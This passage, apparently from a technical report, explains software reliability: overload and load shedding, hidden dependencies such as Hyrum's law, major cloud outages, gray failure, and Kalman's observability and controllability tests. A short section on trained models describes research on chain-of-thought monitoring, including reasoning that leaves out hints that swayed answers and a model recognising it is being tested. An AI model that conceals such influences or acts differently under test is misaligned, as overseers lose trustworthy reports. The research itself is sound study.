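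The model also estimates that recovery time rises sharply if the queue can hold more than about 75 requests, so the long queues that engineers provide to absorb bursts can make a failure last longer. If the server refused new requests whenever 50 were waiting, the wait would stay near five seconds, well below the timeout.

In the same model, load shedding let the system recover quickly when Alvaro and colleagues limited arrivals to eight a second after the surge. The operator has to refuse about 16 percent of normal requests for a short time, but otherwise the server does almost no useful work for much longer. Similarly, if two of the shop's ten servers fail, the shop could refuse 50 of its 850 requests a second and keep serving the other 94 percent.

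These models are quick to use. Alvaro and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon Web Services, report that a load test can take a day or more to set up, while the models' plots take milliseconds. Models with three or fewer servers reproduced many of the problems the team had met in industrial systems. But a model needs an accurate figure for how much work a server can do. The July defect had changed that figure for Microsoft's newer servers under heavy load. Nobody knew this, so a model would have used the old figure and given false reassurance.

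Partitions limit how far a failure can spread, which makes a total outage less likely. They also make a partial outage more likely, because fewer servers can take over the load of one that fails. Suppose the shop divides its ten servers into two groups of five and sends 425 requests a second to each group. If one server fails, the other four in its group each get about 106 requests a second and fail too, while the second group keeps working. The undivided system would have survived the loss of one server but collapsed after losing two.

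Restarting a service slowly can keep waiting traffic from overwhelming it again. In October 2025, a configuration error in Microsoft's Azure cloud service disabled many of the machines that deliver content to users. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that traffic then became unbalanced across the remaining machines, which worsened service even in regions the original error had not affected. Microsoft restored the last working configuration and brought the machines back in phases to avoid a new overload. The outage lasted about eight hours.

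After the 2026 outage, Microsoft decided to combine several of these remedies, keeping failover but restricting where redirected traffic can go. Punto Informatico reports that the company plans to limit Teams failovers to the affected regions by the end of 2026, and to separate gateway capacity for different services and improve its tests by March 2027. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that failure zones will become smaller. Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* reports that company memos seen by Reuters also list load shedding and faster recovery.

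### How often automatic recovery works

Automatic recovery probably prevents far more outages than it causes, though the public evidence is thin. In the statement quoted by Rediff, Lamanna said that Microsoft's systems often route users away from failed servers, and that this normally keeps the service running. He gave no figures, and Microsoft has an interest in defending its design. But large services have so many servers that some are always failing, and they could hardly run for months at a time if each failure interrupted customers.

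The outage supports Lamanna's point. The first Teams failover kept Teams working for about 15 hours after the routing problem, and a second move let it recover before Exchange Online. Huang and colleagues' study supports the point indirectly, because they found only 22 metastable failures in a search of hundreds of incident reports. Most of these outages, though serious enough for a public report, apparently had some other cause, or at least showed no clear sign of metastability.

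A system can prevent most failures without preventing most harm, because one worldwide outage can do more harm than many small ones. Suppose that, without failover, each server fault would cut off 1 percent of users for an hour, an average of 0.6 minutes per user. A day-long outage for everyone adds up to 1,440 minutes per user, as much as 2,400 such faults. A service with three faults a day would take 800 days to have that many. On these figures, failover is worth having if it causes a day-long worldwide outage less than once every 800 days, or a little over two years.

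## How do software systems acquire dependencies that nobody intended?

Failover can make one service depend on another. After Microsoft's Teams traffic moved to the gateway that Exchange Online used, email users depended on how busy Teams was. Microsoft had designed that arrangement, but an unintended dependency is reliance on a component or behaviour that nobody planned or promised to maintain. It is harder to find because no design document mentions it.

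### Hyrum's law

Suppose the online shop's program uses a library (code that other people have written for reuse) to list the courier's delivery options. The documentation says that the list will contain every option but does not mention the order. In practice the cheapest option always comes first, so the shop's programmer writes code that takes the first one. This works for two years. Then the library's maintainers make it faster by changing how it stores the options, and the list comes out in alphabetical order, with Air Express at the top. The shop starts sending orders by air, even though the library still meets its specification and nobody has changed the shop's code.

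Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who worked on the company's core libraries, found that even the simplest change to a library could cause failures in some distant system. This led to what engineers call Hyrum's law, that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, regardless of what is documented. Observable behaviour includes speed and even bugs, and maintainers sometimes keep a bug on purpose because other programs rely on it.

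Unintended dependencies become more likely as a library gains users. If each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of relying on the order of a list the library returns, the chance that at least one of n users does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for 100 users and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000. A repair to a popular library may therefore break programs its maintainers have never heard of.

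### Chubby and the cost of being reliable

Users can also come to rely on how rarely a service fails. Programs on many machines use Chubby, Google's lock service, to agree on matters such as which of them is in charge. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Google's 2006 paper, reports that developers rarely thought about failure and tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team's system of hundreds of machines began recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new master machine, although the switch itself took 14 seconds in one typical installation.

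Developers also used Chubby for jobs its designers had not expected. The most popular was looking up where other programs were running. One team wrote a module that stored a few records in Chubby about data uploads by a small group of people. Two other services then reused the module for many more users, until their data took up more space than that of all Chubby's other clients combined. Moving the data elsewhere took about a year.

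Chubby's engineers reviewed other teams' plans in advance, but developers often could not predict how their services would grow. Google later began deliberately shutting down the worldwide version of Chubby, which failed so rarely that teams had built services that could not work without it. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users build on what a service actually delivers rather than what it promises, and suggests occasionally taking an overly reliable service offline. Engineers shut Chubby down if real failures in a quarter have not used up the downtime its target allows. A target of 99.99 percent, for example, allows about 13 minutes a quarter. Teams then discover an unreasonable dependency soon after adding it, when engineers can simply turn Chubby back on.

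Even known dependencies can together cause more downtime than anyone planned. If a service needs ten others at once, and each is available 99.99 percent of the time and fails independently, all ten are available together only about 99.9 percent of the time. Google advises teams in this position to redesign their service to compensate, or to promise lower availability.

### How far a package can reach

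A programmer who installs one library usually installs many others, because libraries use other libraries. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, measured this in npm, the main collection of reusable JavaScript packages, which held 676,539 packages in April 2018. The average package depended directly on only 2.8 others. But those had dependencies of their own, so installing the average package meant trusting 39 maintainers and 79 other packages, about 76 of which a programmer would miss by checking only the direct dependencies.

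Influence was also very concentrated. Each of the five most influential packages reached more than 134,000 others, directly or indirectly. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of npm. In March 2016, the removal of left-pad, a small utility, made a large share of npm's packages unavailable. In another incident, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of the event-stream package to hand over publishing rights. Zimmermann and colleagues found 1,165 other packages with at least as much reach as event-stream.

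These figures are old, and they measure potential harm, since a program may never run most of the code it installs. But a malicious package can do harm even if the program never uses it, because an npm package can run a script during installation with the full permissions of the person installing it.

### Breaking changes

Library developers can warn users about changes through semantic versioning, a convention for version numbers. A move from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0 is a major release and may break programs that use the library, but a move to 2.5.0 or 2.4.2 should not. An earlier study of Maven Central, the main collection of Java libraries, found that developers often ignored the convention. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with a more accurate tool and seven more years of data, and found much higher compliance. Of 119,879 upgrades, 83.4 percent followed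 the convention. The share of non-major releases with breaking changes fell from 67.7 percent in 2005 to 16.0 percent in 2018, and breaking changes affected only 7.9 percent of the programs that used the libraries.

This is good evidence that a simple shared rule can work across thousands of independent projects. However, Ochoa and colleagues counted only changes that stop an already compiled program from connecting to the new library, such as removing a function, so they would not have counted the courier's reordered list.

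Changes in behaviour appear to be common. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of 97 studies, cites a catalogue of 1,519 breaking changes in npm, of which 68 percent were behavioural. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) cites a study that found such changes, most of them undocumented, in 14 of 15 Java libraries. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat program's plugin for choosing coffee shops, which used the lodash library to pick three random items from a list. In a later version of lodash, the same function ignored the number and returned one item. JavaScript does not check how many values a program passes to a function, so the call still ran, and the plugin got an empty list of coffee shops.

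Many programs also use code from libraries that they do not declare as dependencies. According to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, 61 percent of Maven clients used functions from undeclared libraries that had come in with another library. About 5 percent used parts that the library's developers had marked as internal. Updates broke those clients 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for updates in general.

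Changing a library is usually less dangerous than Hyrum's law can make it sound. On average, other libraries never use 87 percent of a Maven library's public methods (the functions it offers to other programs), so its maintainers could probably change most of them without harm, but they cannot easily tell which ones. Popular methods break about as often as unpopular ones. The effects of changes also fade with distance. *Minimizing Breaking Changes and Redundancy in Mitigating Technical Lag for Java Projects* (2025) found that no changes in libraries more than six steps away affected client programs.

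### Dependencies through data

A compiler can find many of the links between pieces of code, but few tools trace links through data. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to argue that machine-learning systems therefore gather dependencies that are easy to create and hard to detect.

Suppose the shop trains its delivery-cost model on parcel weights from a warehouse scale that reads 100 grams too high. The predictions are accurate, because the error is the same in training and in use. Then the warehouse staff, who don't know that a model uses their weights, repair the scale. The model now receives a weight 100 grams lower than before for the same parcel, so its predictions are too low. Sculley and colleagues call a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners an undeclared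 consumer. The shop's model uses the scale's readings in the same way.

Data that a model doesn't need can still cause it to fail. In one example, a company introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data, and its model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on those products. The company could have found the problem earlier by testing the model without each input in turn, and then removed any input that made little difference.

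One input to a machine-learning model is hard to change in isolation, because training sets the importance of each input in light of all the others. Sculley and colleagues summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Models can also affect each other through users. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the product choices changes what people click on, and so changes the data the review system learns from.

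The 2015 paper offers experience and examples, so it cannot show how common these problems are. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* cites a later study of a related problem, which found 93 changes to default settings in three Python libraries for data analysis and machine learning. One of these changes raised a model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82, which means the result had depended on a setting that the programmer may never have looked at.

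### Amazon's empty address record

DynamoDB is a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to customers and uses to run many of its own services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System, which translates a name into the numeric addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the address record for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia became empty at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025.

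A program called the Planner regularly wrote plans that listed which addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect from separate locations, so that the system could survive the loss of one. The failure took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the latest.
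3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the latest plan with its old one, because it did not repeat its check.
4. The faster Enactor, which was clearing out old plans, deleted that plan and with it every address in the record.

The deletion also stopped all the Enactors from applying new plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The design had relied on each Enactor finishing soon after its check, which was normal but not guaranteed. Hyrum's law predicts this kind of reliance on speed, which here arose between copies of the same program.

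AWS restored the record by 2:25 am, but the outage lasted nearly twelve hours longer. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, used DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2's records of which machines it could use had expired. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 had so many records to renew that they expired again before it finished, an overload much like a retry storm. AWS had no established procedure for this. Once new servers could start, some failed their health checks because they had to wait for their network settings. Load balancers then removed working capacity. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat.

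Some of this reliance was intended. AWS knew that its services used DynamoDB, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 that had also spread to other services. Redshift, a service for analysing data, is a clearer example of an unintended dependency. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not run Redshift queries with one common type of login because the software looked up users' groups through Northern Virginia, which AWS calls a defect.

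The AWS Support Center, where customers report problems, moved to another region as planned. Its designers had also built it to bypass the system that supplies account details if requests to that system failed. Instead, the account system returned invalid responses, which locked out legitimate customers.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks, partly with a trained model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The model needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request used in the estimate. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes so that the model can keep up with new attacks.

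According to Cloudflare (2025), a query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database. This had worked because its results covered only one database. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions to make access to a second database explicit, as part of an effort to improve security and reliability. The second database had tables with the same names, so the query began returning duplicates.

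The program that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit looked generous. The new file contained more than 200, and the program crashed, which put error pages on websites that relied on Cloudflare. (The company says that the file doubled in size, which alone would give only about 120 features. It does not explain the difference.)

Cloudflare introduced the permissions change to its database gradually, but the file the database produced went quickly to every machine. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to find. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, so the network could recover and fail again every five minutes. Engineers first suspected an attack, especially because the company's status page, which ran on another firm's equipment, happened to go down too. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control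 panel because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an older file, and the last problems ended at 17:06.

The permissions change had corrected the list of tables, just as the warehouse staff had corrected the scale. Cloudflare has since decided to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users. That should catch an oversized file. Similar checks on CrowdStrike's pattern files would have prevented its 2024 failure.

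### Inventories, deliberate outages and strict interfaces

A dependency inventory is a list of the components that a system uses, including those that arrive with other components. When someone discovers a security hole, a company can use its inventory to look up which of its programs contain the faulty code. Inventories can also cover whole services. Meta (2026) tracks dependencies between its systems to make sure that none would prevent recovery from an outage, for example because a repair tool needs the system it is meant to repair.

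Inventories are often incomplete. In 2019, npm's own tool for finding known vulnerabilities checked only direct dependencies, according to Zimmermann and colleagues. In *brownouts reveal system boundaries*, the programmer jyn describes an employer's time-tracking service that went down with Cloudflare, which jyn had not known it used. Even a complete inventory would list only the components, not what programs expect of them. The shop's inventory would include the courier's library but nothing about the order of the library's list.

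Some dependencies also form too quickly to be inventoried. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) is about AI coding agents that change the same file at the same time. In a hypothetical example, one agent mistakenly makes a billing function leave out the last day of each month. A second agent's test then fails, so that agent alters its own function to match, and undoing the original mistake no longer repairs the program. Russo examined 33,105 changes by agents in 2,731 software projects. In 13 projects, which contained 42.5 percent of the changes, so many changes overlapped that the model predicts a fault would keep spreading if it crossed even one overlap in twenty. The study measured overlaps, not actual faults, so it shows that faults could spread but not how often they do.

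Deliberate outages, a form of fault injection, can reveal undocumented dependencies. jyn would like all internet providers to shut down for at least 24 hours a year, so that hospitals and water plants have to keep a backup plan. Providers are unlikely to volunteer, and Google plans such outages only for internal services, because customers would leave.

Turning a service off does not test what happens when it returns wrong data. AWS's Support Center could handle an account system that failed to respond but not one that responded incorrectly, and Cloudflare's database never stopped responding. Short test outages can also miss slow effects. EC2's records expired gradually over two and a half hours, so a ten-minute test would probably not have caused the later overload.

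Strict interfaces define exactly what one program may request from another. A compiler can enforce much of this, catching missing functions and wrong types of data, but not a changed order or default. Programmers can avoid surprises by keeping every library at a fixed version, but then they also miss security patches. Automatic tools can propose new versions, though *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) notes that widely used ones do not repair the programs that an update breaks. AI models can now write many of those repairs, but they need good tests to find changes in behaviour, and most projects that use libraries lack such tests.

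Developers can also make it impractical to rely on behaviour they have not promised. Google suggests designing a service so that it does not run faster when few people are using it. Similarly, if the courier's library had shuffled its list every time, the shop's programmer would have noticed the mistake on the first day. But developers cannot vary everything, because every answer takes some amount of time and arrives in some form. Another customer might even use the shuffled list to spread parcels evenly among delivery services, and would then depend on the shuffle.

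## How much of a running system can its operators see?

Overloads and hidden dependencies do less harm if operators notice them early. But operators can measure only part of what a running system does and must infer the rest. In the early 1960s, the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out when measurements are enough to reconstruct a system's whole internal state.

### Kalman's test

A system is observable in Kalman's sense if someone who knows its rules can work out its complete state from a record of its inputs and outputs. Suppose the online shop has one queue of orders awaiting payment and another of orders awaiting packing, and a sensor counts only the packing queue. Operators can still work out the length of the payment queue if they know that, every hour, the packers ship half the orders in their queue and a tenth of the payment queue moves into it. Say the sensor reads 100 and, an hour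 later, 70. The packers left 50 of the first 100 orders, so the other 20 came from the payment queue, which must have held 200 at the first reading.

If paid orders go to a different warehouse, the sensor reads 100, then 50, then 25, no matter how many orders are awaiting payment.

*Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018) sets out the general test for linear systems. The system's rules are written as a matrix A and the sensor as a row C. The test uses the rows C, CA, CA² and so on, with as many rows as the system has variables. The system is observable if no row is a combination of the others. For the shop, C is (1, 0) because the sensor counts only the packing queue. When the queues are coupled, CA is (0.5, 0.1), which is independent of C. When they are not coupled, CA is (0.5, 0), which is half of C and adds no information.

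A sensor can respond to two variables without revealing the value of each. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) describes a circuit in which the magnetic flux in a coil and the charge on a capacitor both affect the measured current. The current depends only on the difference between them, so it would not change if both rose by the same amount. Kalman also proved that experiments on a linear system's inputs and outputs can identify only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable. Testers who work only from outside a system may therefore miss part of it, however many tests they run.

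Observability is a matter of degree, although the test gives only a yes or no. If only one in 1,000 orders in the payment queue moved to the packers each hour, the shop would still pass the test. But a miscount of one order in the second reading would change the estimate of the payment queue by 1,000 orders, compared with ten before. *Dynamic Sensor Selection for Biomarker Discovery* describes the same problem in a 13-variable model of a yeast cell. Measuring any one gene is enough in theory, but in practice the rows of the test are so close to being combinations of one another that the measurements reveal much less.

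### Watching a few parts of a large network

Sensors cost money, so engineers want to know how few they need. Liu, Slotine and Barabási used a network's pattern of connections to work out which parts need sensors (*Observability of complex systems*, 2013). Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues then studied how accurate the resulting picture would be if the sensor readings had small random errors (*Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, 2015).

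In their model, each node's state changes in response to its neighbours, and an observer uses sensor readings to estimate the whole network's initial state. The estimate's accuracy depends on which combination of changes is being estimated, such as one server's queue growing while its neighbour's shrinks. For the combination that is hardest to estimate, the variance of the estimate (its average squared error) grows roughly as e^(N/S), where N is the number of nodes and S the number of sensors. For 100 nodes, this factor is about 7 with 50 sensors, 22,000 with ten and 485 million with five. The formula leaves out a constant, so these figures are useful only for comparison.

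The result assumes that the network is linear, so doubling a disturbance doubles its effects, and that it returns to rest by itself. It also assumes that the links work equally in both directions, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the observer knows exactly how the nodes affect one another. Yan and colleagues defend linearity on the grounds that nonlinear systems behave almost linearly close to equilibrium. That may hold for a cloud service during small disturbances, but it fails in a retry storm, where behaviour changes sharply once requests begin to time out. A cloud company therefore cannot use the formula to decide how many sensors to install. The formula does show that watching a tenth of a network can leave some joint changes almost invisible, and that a few more sensors can help a great deal. Operators may never need to see some of those changes.

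### Logs, metrics and traces

Software companies use "observability" more loosely. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that provides tools for collecting data about running software, describes it as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it. Engineers mostly rely on three kinds of data. Logs are messages with a time attached, metrics are numbers summarised over a period, and traces follow one request through all the services that handle it. A trace of a slow order might show that the shop's own program took 0.2 seconds and the courier's computer took six.

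The O'Reilly book chapter *What Is Observability?* objects to defining observability by these "three pillars". It argues that engineers should be able to explain any state a system gets into, even one nobody has seen before, without adding new code. The chapter acknowledges that its writers sell observability tools, but its point about summaries is fair. Suppose the shop's graph shows that 99.99 percent of ten million requests were fast. The 1,000 slow ones might all have come from customers who used a voucher after a return, and the graph would not show this. An engineer could discover it by sorting the slow requests, but only if somebody had thought to record vouchers and returns.

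Neither industrial definition comes with a test like Kalman's. According to Shkuro's *Mastering Distributed Tracing*, the engineer Bryan Cantrill argued in 2018 that such a test would be useless for software because programs are too complex ever to pass it. His argument is reasonable if operators want to reconstruct everything, but they seldom need that much. The harder problem is that nobody can list in advance the questions operators will need to answer.

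### Gray failure

Failover and automatic repair work only if a program detects that a part has failed. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to describe failures that such programs miss. In a gray failure, at least one person or program using a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy.

Gray failures often begin when a part slows down, loses some messages or runs short of capacity instead of stopping. Monitors miss these failures when they check something too simple, such as a heartbeat, which is a regular signal that a part is still running. In some Azure incidents, a virtual server had severe network trouble, for example because of a faulty driver, but its heartbeats reached the monitor by a different route, so no repair began until a customer complained.

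Hardware can fail in this way too. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collects 101 reports of hardware that kept running, but far more slowly than it should have. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes how a connection inside a computer can drop to its lowest speed, 12.8 times slower than normal, without producing an error report.

One Azure failure shows how automatic repair can make matters worse. Storage management software assigned new data to servers. One server was very short of capacity, but a bug in its resource reporting hid this, so the software kept sending it data until it crashed. The server restarted and looked healthy, so the software sent it more data and it crashed again. After several rounds, a failure detector classified the server as beyond repair and removed it. This reduced total storage and put more pressure on the remaining servers, some of which then went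 through the same cycle. The problem was already spreading from server to server by the time the system registered a general failure.

Spare equipment can also increase the harm from undetected faults. Suppose a network has 20 central switches, and each request needs answers from 100 servers, each reached through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that a request uses a particular switch is 1 − (19/20)^100, or more than 99 percent. If that switch stops, the network sends messages through the others. But if it silently loses some messages, the network keeps using it, and the losses can delay nearly any request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one has this kind of fault.

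Huang, Guo and colleagues believed that gray failure was behind most cloud incidents, and Li and Huang (2024), in a talk also called *Gray Failure*, still blamed it for most major breakdowns. Both statements are judgements based on direct experience, not counts. Borrill, who promotes a network protocol meant to make uncertainty about failures explicit, cites figures from ByteDance, which recorded 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months. If implicit failures are roughly those without a clear error message, they made up about 13 percent of the total. Gray failure could still cause most major incidents, because a failure that a monitor detects at once is less likely to grow into one.

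### The Facebook outage of October 2021

Operators can lose sight of a system at the moment it fails. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone because a bug in an audit tool kept the tool from blocking it.

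Facebook's smaller sites ran its name servers, which answer Domain Name System queries. If one of these sites could not reach the data centres, it stopped advertising its servers to the rest of the internet, because it probably had a bad connection. This rule works well when one site has a problem. During the outage, every site lost contact at once and stopped advertising its servers, so the name servers became unreachable even though they were still working.

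During the outage, Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was also down. Many of their diagnostic tools did not work because they depended on the name servers that had failed. The engineers could confirm the cause only after Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict security slowed both entry and changes to the equipment. People outside the company could see even less. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* explains that the first visible symptom was failing name servers, although the trouble had started in the backbone.

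Facebook did not report how much the loss of its tools prolonged the outage, but its account leaves little doubt that it delayed the repair. The company was better prepared for the restart. It had regularly practised taking whole regions offline, though never the whole backbone, and it used that experience to restore services gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic and electricity use could have caused new failures. In Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, the security researcher Fred Cohen calls the company negligent for letting a single action have such consequences. His criticism is of the network's design more than its monitoring, but building a diagnostic tool that fails along with the system is also a design fault. A few tools on separate equipment, with their own list of addresses, would have been useful.

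### Looking inside a trained model

Developers can record every number inside a trained model while it runs, so they have far more complete measurements than the operators of a cloud service. But they lack a reliable way to interpret those measurements. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a model, often responds to many unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces the model's behaviour.

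Many recent language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than internal activity, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave openly available models questions with misleading hints and looked at cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. A monitor that read only the final answer would miss 55.4 percent of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and more than 90 percent for two of the models. Reading the reasoning therefore helps a great deal, at least with hints of this kind, but in 11.8 percent of the influenced cases neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

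The size of that gap depends on the task. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did better when an extra condition shaped the steps leading to the final answer than when a cue mainly affected the answer itself. Monitors can learn more from a model that has to work through a hard problem in writing than from one that could have answered immediately.

Examining a model's internal activity and reading its writing can also lead to different conclusions about how well people understand it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available reasoning models as they reasoned about security vulnerabilities. They used probes, small programs trained to read information from internal activity, and switched parts of that activity off. They found evidence that the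 models represented relevant information and that it influenced the output. Yet a monitor that read the models' writing and had the correct answer did no better on new cases than one that always gave the most common verdict.

The other test, in which the models answered factual questions that came with a hint from a supposed authority, produced the opposite pattern. A monitor correctly distinguished the answers that the hint had changed from those it had not, but seven kinds of internal analysis did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The cause may have been spread across much of the model, or the methods may not have been good enough to find it. In either case, a developer could have detected the behaviour without knowing what to repair.

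Some researchers now judge interpretability by whether it helps with a specific task instead of aiming to explain a whole model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one team's move to this approach. Its first example is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. An internal sign of such recognition would help testers decide which results to trust, even if the rest of the model remained unexplained.

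### Does more data give more control?

More data helps when it covers something existing monitors miss. In one Azure incident, measurements inside the virtual server showed its network traffic falling soon after the fault began, while the outside monitor still reported a healthy machine. Huang, Guo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several signs of health and combining reports from many places. Microsoft's engineers did this when virtual servers lost contact with their disks. The computing, storage and network teams had sometimes blamed one another, but engineers could trace many of the failures to an overloaded storage system or a restarted switch by mapping them onto the network's layout. Huang later presented Panorama, a system that makes ordinary components monitor the parts they use.

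Collecting data also has drawbacks. Frequent probes add work to a system that may already be struggling, and each new alarm can go off falsely. Suppose the shop checks 2,000 measurements every minute, and each check has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. That is 2.88 million checks and about 29 false alarms a day. If a serious fault happens once every ten days, engineers will see nearly 290 false alarms for each real fault, and may start to ignore alarms. With 20,000 measurements, there would be a false alarm about every five minutes.

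Engineers can avoid many false alarms by recording many measurements but setting alarms on only a few. If the shop has alarms on only five measurements that reflect what customers experience, such as the share of failed orders, it will have about one false alarm every two weeks. It can keep the other measurements for investigations. Shkuro similarly argues that one faulty copy of a program among thousands is no reason to wake an engineer, but that a record of which copy it was may later help to explain an outage. But an alarm on the overall share of failed orders will miss a fault that affects only a few customers, so the shop has to accept some gray failures if it wants people to take its alarms seriously.

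Even perfect information helps operators only if they can act on it. Microsoft's engineers found the defect behind the November 2026 email outage but could not remove it quickly. The limit is stricter in Kalman's circuit, where an engineer can determine the difference between the flux and the charge from the current but cannot change that difference by applying any voltage.

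## How far can a complex system be steered, according to control theory?

A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any starting state to any chosen state in a finite time. Kalman's circuit does not meet this definition. Operators rarely need that much control, but engineers can test for it exactly, at least in simple cases.

### Kalman's test with two queues

In the earlier example of the shop's two queues, the packers ship half the packing queue every hour, and a tenth of the payment queue moves into the packing queue. Managers can now also add orders to the payment queue, or remove them, at the end of each hour. The packing queue holds 100 orders and the payment queue 200, and the managers want 60 and 200 two hours later. If they do nothing, the queues will hold 53 and 162. If they add 70 orders after the first hour and remove 25 after the second, the queues will hold 60 and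 200.

Kalman's test determines whether managers could do this for any pair of targets. The column B lists the input's direct effect on each variable. Here B is (0, 1), because the managers change only the payment queue. Multiplying by the matrix A gives AB = (0.1, 0.9), the effect an hour later. With N variables, the test uses B, AB and so on up to A^(N−1)B, and the system is controllable if N of these columns are independent. The inputs can move the state only by a mixture of these columns, and waiting longer adds no new direction.

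The shop passes the test, because neither column is a multiple of the other. If managers could change only the packing queue, B would be (1, 0) and AB would be (0.5, 0), which is half of B. The shop would then fail it, because changing the packing queue doesn't affect the orders awaiting payment.

As Liu and Barabási (2016) explain in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, controllability and observability are mathematical duals. Reversing every arrow in a network and replacing its sensors with inputs turns the test for observability into the test for controllability. In a system where orders flow from a payment queue to a packing queue, a sensor on the packing queue can reveal the state of both queues, and an input to the payment queue can steer both.

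A weak link between the queues makes the payment queue hard to estimate and the packing queue hard to steer. If only one in 1,000 orders moved to the packers each hour, managers would have to add 7,000 orders to the payment queue to raise the packing queue by seven, then remove nearly all of them an hour later. To lower the packing queue by seven, they would have to remove 7,000 orders from a queue of 200, which is impossible. The shop would still pass Kalman's test, because the linear model allows negative queue lengths.

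### Finding the fewest inputs

Suppose one setting controls the load on two identical servers. Engineers can raise or lower both loads together, but they cannot change the difference between them. A separate input to either server would solve the problem. Finding where such extra inputs are needed is much harder in a large network. A network of N nodes has about 2^N sets of nodes to try, and Kalman's test for controllability requires the exact strength of every link.

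In 2011, Liu, Slotine and Barabási published a method that needs only a map of the links. It relies on a result from the 1970s that if a network is controllable for some set of link strengths, it is controllable for almost all of them. The method has three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each node to every node it directly affects.
2. Choose as many arrows as possible so that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node.
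3. Give a separate input to every node at which no chosen arrow ends. If there is no such node, give one input to any node.

The nodes that receive inputs are called driver nodes. Each node can independently steer only one of the nodes it affects. In a chain of ten services, each service steers the next, so one input at the start is enough. If one service directly affects nine others, it can independently steer only one of them, so engineers need nine inputs: one for that service and one for each of the other eight. A computer can quickly find the smallest set of driver nodes, even for a large network.

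Liu and Barabási report that in large random networks with many links, the share of driver nodes falls by a factor of about seven each time the average number of links per node rises by four. Networks with a few very large hubs can need inputs to almost every node.

These counts depend heavily on how each node behaves by itself. Suppose every server also clears its backlog at its own rate. Each node then has an arrow to itself, the method can choose all of those arrows, and a single input appears to be enough for a network of any size. Liu and Barabási attribute this result to the assumption that the rates are independent. If every node has the same rate, the network needs as many inputs as it would without these arrows. A count of driver nodes therefore means little unless engineers know how the rates are related.

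### The cost of steering through a few nodes

A few inputs may be enough to steer a network only if they can be enormous. Control theorists measure the effort by squaring the input and adding it up over time, and they call the total "control energy" even when no physical energy is involved. In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) calculated this energy for networks with the smallest possible set of driver nodes.

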